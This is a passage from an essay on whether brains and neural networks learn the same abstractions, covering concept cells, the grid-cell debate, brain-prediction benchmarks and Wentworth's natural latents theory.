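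This can lead CLIP to make mistakes that people do not make. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. When they covered a picture of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP labelled the poodle a piggy bank. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP called the apple an iPod, whereas a person would read the label and still recognize the apple.

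The popular name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is also misleading, because these cells probably respond to many things. Researchers can show a patient only a limited number of pictures, so if each cell responded to only one thing, they would rarely find a picture that triggered it. In 2006, Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated that such a cell responds to about 0.5 per cent of the things a person can recognise, which would be about 50 things for someone who can recognise 10,000.

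The triggers may be related. The cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. This recalls Cammarata's idea that a neuron starts with one trigger and gradually adds related ones. But an example or two can't show that brains and networks acquire their triggers in the same way, and researchers can't examine earlier versions of a patient's brain as they can examine saved copies of a network.

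Concept cells, like curve cells, were found in brains before similar units were found in artificial networks. Goh and colleagues knew about Quiroga's work and had a description of what to look for. Their finding supports the idea that brains and networks can form similar abstractions, but it did not predict a discovery about the brain.

### The dispute over grid cells

A network may also resemble a brain because its designers made choices that produce the resemblance. The best-known dispute about this concerns grid cells, which Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues described in rats in 2005. Each cell fires at many places as the animal moves around, and these places form a regular triangular grid.

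Starting in 2018, several teams trained networks to track an animal's position from its speed and direction. Some of the artificial neurons developed similar grids, although nobody had programmed them to. This seemed to show that grids are a natural solution to navigation that both brains and networks had developed.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether a network developed grids depended heavily on what the researchers trained it to output.

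In the networks that developed grids, the target was usually not the position itself but the activity of simulated place cells. Real place cells fire mainly when an animal is in one location. The simulated ones had an unusual profile, with a bump of activity at the preferred location and a ring of negative activity around it. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the profile is a bell-shaped bump of width σ, minus a broader bump with twice the variance and the same total area. We can split this profile into waves across space. The strength of a wave with frequency k is proportional to

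S(k) = exp(−σ²k²/2) − exp(−σ²k²)

This is zero when k = 0 and largest when k ≈ 1.18/σ, so the target favours waves of one particular length. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular grid with a spacing of

4π / (√3 · k) ≈ 6.2σ

If the researchers choose a width of 10 centimetres, the grid points will be about 62 centimetres apart, and doubling the width doubles the spacing. Without the negative ring, only the first term of S(k) is left. That term is largest at k = 0, so no particular spacing stands out.

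On this view, the researchers had built much of the result into the training target, even if unintentionally. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such networks did not predict grid cells or show what problem grid cells solve in the brain, because many networks solved the same problem without grid cells.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the earlier networks, replied that their theory already explained which choices lead to grids. Networks that lack the necessary conditions should not develop grids, so many failures do not refute the theory. This is a fair defence, but it is incompatible with the simpler claim that learning to navigate is enough to produce grids. Schaeffer, Fiete and others later obtained grids with several different spacings by training networks without simulated place cells. They used objectives based on what a good code for position should achieve, so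 their results also depended on assumptions about what the networks should learn.

High-low frequency detectors are less open to this criticism. Nobody expected them or adjusted InceptionV1 to produce them, and other image networks have them too. Their match with mouse neurons may be looser than the match between artificial and biological grid cells, but it is harder to attribute to choices made to reproduce a known finding.

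### What brain-prediction scores measure

Researchers often compare whole networks with brains by using one to predict the other. They show the same images to a network and an animal, then look for a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts each biological neuron's response:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Researchers use some images to fit weights that predict brain activity from a network's activations, then test the predictions on other images. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score combine such results and rank networks by how well they predict activity in different visual areas.

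A high score shows that a simple readout of the network's activations can recover much of what drives the neuron's response. This is informative because recovery would be harder from a poorly chosen layer or network. However, the sum can combine hundreds of artificial neurons, none of which needs to resemble the biological one. For example, a fur detector could help predict the activity of a cell that responds to dogs. Like a similarity score, a prediction score gives no information about the connections in either system.

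What a match between a network and a brain shows depends on how the researchers trained the network. Ding and colleagues trained theirs on recordings from mice, so its median score of 0.71 shows that it imitates mouse neurons well, not that a network trained for another purpose would come to resemble a mouse brain. Karantzas and colleagues' model of V4 is closer to a test of that. They took a network that had learned to classify photographs, left it unchanged, and trained only the weighted sums. The model's predictions reached a correlation of at least 0.4 for 52 per cent of V4 neurons. The figure for V1 was 98 per cent, but for V1 they had adjusted the network itself to fit the recordings, so the two figures do not show that classification networks are more like V1 than V4.

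Such scores also do not identify the mechanism behind a neuron's responses, because networks with different designs and training can make similar predictions about the same cells. Karantzas and colleagues trained a second model of V4, with a different design, on the recordings alone, and it largely agreed with the first about which images would excite or suppress each neuron.

Scores also need to be judged against a realistic upper limit, because even within one species, the same brain area responds somewhat differently to the same stimulus in different individuals. Aran Nayebi, who compares networks with brains, makes this point in an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*. If one mouse's neurons predicted another's with a correlation of 0.6, a network that reached 0.57 would be nearly as good a guide to a mouse's brain as another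 mouse is, although 0.57 might look mediocre on its own.

Ding and colleagues tested their model by generating new images, which is more demanding than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. The images separate properties that usually occur together, so if a model relied on the wrong property, its images would often fail to excite the real neuron. But a model can pass this test too without sharing the brain's wiring. Ding and colleagues' network has a core of only three convolutional layers and does not reproduce the route that signals take from a mouse's eye to its cortex.

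Researchers can also study the internal workings of models trained on brain recordings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) added a sparse autoencoder to a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. Researchers could use the features found this way to decide what to look for in the animals. To show that a circuit in the transformer also exists in the brain, they would have to trace matching connections between the biological neurons.

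## Why different learners might draw the same distinctions

Curve detectors form in image networks of different designs, and some cells in monkeys also prefer curves. One explanation is that the world itself favours certain distinctions, so any good learner ends up drawing them. The argument runs as follows:

1. For much of the world, a short summary loses little that matters.
2. Learners with limited capacity do better if they find such summaries.
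3. For any given part of the world, few summaries serve well.
4. Capable learners will therefore find the same ones.

The best-known version of this idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits in a summary much smaller than the system itself. Second, people already use these summaries as the concepts of everyday thought and language. Third, learners of many different designs arrive at roughly the same summaries.

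The main support for the first premise is that science works. Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* uses the example of the gas law PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume, amount and temperature without mentioning any particular molecule. If every molecule mattered, no experimenter could control enough of them to repeat a result. But some things are hard to summarize, such as a phone number, which is useless with two digits missing.

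The 2026 LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses an apple as an example. An exact physical description of the apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Because memory and computation are limited, brains, video compression and image networks all work more efficiently by treating the apple as a single object.

The third premise is harder to defend, because two quite different summaries might be equally short and useful. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a summary is essentially unique.

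### All and only the shared information

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Take a gas that has settled down in a sealed box. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two separate regions, with the position and speed of every molecule, and let Λ be a proposed summary. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, learning more about one region tells us nothing about the other.
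- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). We can work out Λ from either region alone.

Temperature almost exactly meets both conditions. Each region has enough molecules to give a precise estimate of it, and once we know the temperature, knowing the details on the left doesn't help us predict those on the right. Knowing only that the box is "warmer than 20 degrees" isn't enough for mediation, because it leaves out some of what the regions have in common. A list of every molecule in the box fails redundancy because it includes details that we can learn from only one region.

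The same test works across time. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* treats the states of an isolated gas at two widely separated times as the parts. Energy is conserved, so it can be calculated from either state, while chaos destroys the connection between the other details. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth stresses that this is a fact about the gas. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' speeds, so a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all soon be left with the same few useful quantities: energy, volume and the number of molecules.

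Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines every variable satisfying redundancy. If a fact can be learned from either region alone, it is part of what connects them, so a variable that accounts for the whole connection must include it. Two natural latents for the same regions therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label the possibilities, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

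A coin example shows how the theorem works when its conditions hold only approximately. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once we know it. The more common side nearly satisfies redundancy, because the same side usually comes up more often in both batches. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither batch. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

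### What the theorems assume

Suppose Alice explains the gas by its temperature, and Bob uses some other variable that fully accounts for the connection between the regions. The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the exact state of either region as his variable. For the guarantee to hold, each state must determine Alice's variable on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

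The proof shows that the guarantee can hold even if Bob has never thought of temperature. His variable could be a list of every molecule on the left, which determines the temperature. As in the earlier problem of "decoding from the retina", the information is available, but nothing shows that Bob uses it.

The argument depends on learners having limited capacity. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a learner that must pass information through a narrow channel should tend to keep it and discard the rest. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it is useful to a learner that can't rely on any single input. Wentworth and Lorell present both points as intuitions, not theorems. Even if they are right, two learners could encode temperature differently and compute with it through different circuits. *The Plan* acknowledges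 that natural latents specify what information a system must pass on but specify much less about how to represent it.

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, and they apply only where a natural latent exists. Suppose two trick coins each land heads half the time but match on 90 per cent of throws. An empty summary leaves the 0.53 bits of information they share unexplained. Using the first coin's result as the summary explains the match, but someone who sees only the second coin still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that result. No summary can both fully explain the match and be known for certain from either coin alone.

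Everyday concepts are harder to fit than temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers treating individual dogs as the parts, but a single dog may not show what dogs are like in general, while a larger sample might. Wentworth and Lorell recommend using larger samples for a biased die, where one roll gives little information about the bias but each half of 1,000 rolls gives a good estimate.

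A looser definition covers more cases. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same point, then once you have seen one, the other adds almost no information about the temperature. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* proposed a proof in 2025 that whenever a variable approximately meets this looser standard, some variable also approximately meets the strict one. In this example, that variable would be roughly whether the bathroom is cold enough for fog. The proof relied on a result that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed to be wrong. Lorell (2025) reported this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which repaired the result for a different measure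 of error. A new proof of the full claim followed in August 2026. The claim matters in practice because researchers can search data for the looser kind of latent more easily.

### Separating the rival explanations

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Two networks that share all four might develop the same features even if the world favoured no particular distinctions.

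*The Plan* proposes training networks with several architectures on several datasets and looking for what they all represent. To separate the explanations, researchers would need every combination. For example, they could train two architectures on photographs taken by people and on footage of the same places from cameras drifting on balloons, with the same task throughout. The explanations predict different patterns of agreement:

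| Networks compared | Data explain the match | Architecture explains it | The world's structure explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, different architecture | High | Low | High |
| Different data, same architecture | Low | High | High |
| Both different | Low | Low | High |

Real results would probably be mixed, and different features could match different columns. Researchers would also need untrained networks as a baseline, since even untrained networks can look alike.

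### Data made by people

People choose what to photograph, where to stand and what to focus on, and they write the captions, so image datasets reflect their choices. In a 2023 blog post quoted by Willison (2024), James Betker of OpenAI wrote that nearly all sufficiently large models trained long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point, whatever their architecture or optimizer. He was describing models' behavior, and later studies have found that networks can behave alike while differing inside. But if he was even partly right, agreement between models could be better evidence about their dataset than about the world.

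Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. They attribute this to sampling error, which shrinks as a model is trained on more examples. If they are right, more data would bring models closer together, but towards the pattern in human writing, which may differ from the pattern in the world.

High-low frequency detectors make a good test case, because they often respond to a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* concedes that an extreme synthetic dataset might not produce them. Imagine training a network on computer-generated scenes in which everything is in focus. If it formed no such detectors, we would have reason to think that they depend on the optics of cameras. (Eyes also have lenses, so animals could share a feature that depends on blur.)

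However, the detectors also respond where brushed metal meets a shiny screen, so they might persist without blur. A second set of scenes could remove blur and also give every surface equally fine texture. If the detectors disappeared only with this second set, they would depend on differences between surfaces, which exist independently of photography.

An animal with different senses and needs is a harder case. One that finds its way mainly by smell would have no use for detecting blur, and because scents linger, "who was here an hour ago" might be one of its basic categories. But it would still have to avoid walking into trees and other solid objects. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* therefore predicts that solid objects are a much more widespread abstraction than anything specific to vision.

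Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not directly cover this animal and a person, because they do not observe the same things. But the redundancy condition suggests that they might share abstractions about where a tree is, because light, touch and echoes all carry that information. Only light carries information about the tree's colour. Researchers could test this by training one network on sonar recordings and another on photographs of the same rooms. If the main argument is right, the two networks should have matching features for the positions of objects but not for colour.

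### Architecture and learning rule

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares learned abstractions to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately because both needed to swim fast. That shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but have a very different shape.

The post's machine learning example is work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people would, but a change that people barely notice can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. Fooling these classifiers took changes that also made sense to people. For instance, when an image of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, it gained a dark outline and the cloud's white areas became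 snow.

The photographs alone were therefore not enough to produce a humanlike concept of a mountain. This counts against the idea that any capable learner will find this concept, but a defender of the main argument could reply that requiring consistency across resolutions gave the classifier a fact about the world, that real objects stay the same when we see them from further away. The post's author worries that a language model's concept of goodness might similarly match ours in ordinary cases but differ under pressure.

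The learning rule could also produce agreement by itself. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern ideal reasoners who already make the same predictions. Gradient descent has to reach its predictions through small improvements, and a commenter on *The Plan* argues that it can't feasibly find a solution whose thousand parts are useless until all of them are in place. If so, networks trained this way would all miss the same solutions, however good those solutions were. Comparing them with evolved networks would help to test this. In the comparison described earlier, an evolved network and one trained by gradient descent drew the same skull with very different internal parts. A similar experiment with networks that recognise many kinds of object would be more informative.

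### Different rewards for the same scene

Suppose two learners look at the same photographs of mushrooms. One is rewarded for telling poisonous from edible, and the other for telling fresh from rotten. If each can keep only one bit of information about a mushroom, they will draw different distinctions, and neither will be wrong. The claim that few summaries serve well therefore holds only for a given prediction task.

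The gas is unusual because even someone who cares only about where one molecule will be in a minute has no better summary than everyone else. Chaos makes the molecule's starting position useless for that prediction. Mushrooms keep many independent properties for days, so different goals can favour different summaries. A learner that had to predict everything that might happen to a mushroom would need both distinctions. This may be why networks trained on broad tasks such as predicting text seem to have so much in common. Bangachev and colleagues also cite evidence that models with similar training objectives are more alike.

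Researchers could use these two rewards to train networks with the same architecture on the same mushroom photographs, then look for features that neither reward directly requires, such as a detector for the edge of the cap. If both networks formed and used the same detector, a shared reward could not be the explanation, because their rewards differed. To rule out the shared photographs and architecture as explanations, the researchers would have to change those too.

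### Parts that people can already name

Agreement between networks may look more common than it is because researchers notice familiar features. Suppose two networks have 100 features each and share 20 of them. People can name 10 of the shared features but only 2 of the other 80 in each network. Anyone who studied only the named features of one network would find that 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, also occur in the other, although only 20 per cent of all its features do.

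The remedy is to match features between networks before anyone labels them, including features that nobody can describe. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this with neurons in GPT-2. Only a few per cent had close counterparts in separately trained copies of the model, but most of those were easy to interpret. We would expect this if people have words for the distinctions that many learners draw, as Wentworth's hypothesis implies. It could also be that simple features are easier both to learn and to name. Comparing features of equal complexity would help to distinguish these explanations.

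### From agreement to reality

Even if an experiment ruled out all these rival explanations, it would not by itself show that the learners had discovered how the world is really divided. Landau and Keren note that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis has links to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. The philosopher Larry Laudan attacked that view in 1981 with a list of theories that had succeeded for a time but turned out to be false. Physicists had agreed on one of them, the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, even though no such fluid exists.

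Natural latents offer a partial reply. Physicists gave up caloric but kept temperature, because any later theory also needed it to explain how separate parts of a gas are related. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use their conditions to check which concepts are likely to survive a change of theory. The conditions apply to summaries such as temperature, not to a theory's account of what underlies them, such as caloric.

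Landau and Keren themselves object that similar activations are not enough to establish what two networks represent. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an internal state comes to represent something by helping a system succeed through evolution, design or learning. On this view, a perfect copy of a person, created by a lightning strike in a swamp, would have no settled thoughts at first but could acquire them by interacting with the world. A trained network's states can likewise represent things even though the network never evolved. To compare what two networks represent, researchers would need circuit analysis to find out what each network's states do.

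### Real patterns

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every detail, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose a picture of black and white bars has 900 dots, and printing errors have flipped some of them at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, describing the bars takes a few bits and specifying the wrong dots takes about 73 more. At 25 per cent, specifying the wrong dots takes about 730 bits, so the pattern is fainter but still real. At 50 per cent, describing the bars and the errors is no shorter than listing every dot, so by Dennett's test there is no pattern.

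By this standard, the curve in a photograph is real even for an animal without eyes. Dennett also allowed that two observers could find different patterns in the same data. One might prefer a simple description with many exceptions, and the other a longer description with fewer. If both descriptions save space and lead to useful predictions, he thought no further fact determines which observer has found the true pattern.

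Dennett's view therefore supports the claim that the world contains structure worth summarising, but not the claim that only a few summaries work well. The mushroom learners could each have found a real pattern without finding the same one. Where a natural latent exists, learners have less choice about how to summarise, because every complete account of how the parts are connected must contain that latent. Physicists can say what the latent is for a gas, but nobody has yet measured how closely our ordinary concept of a dog meets the two conditions.
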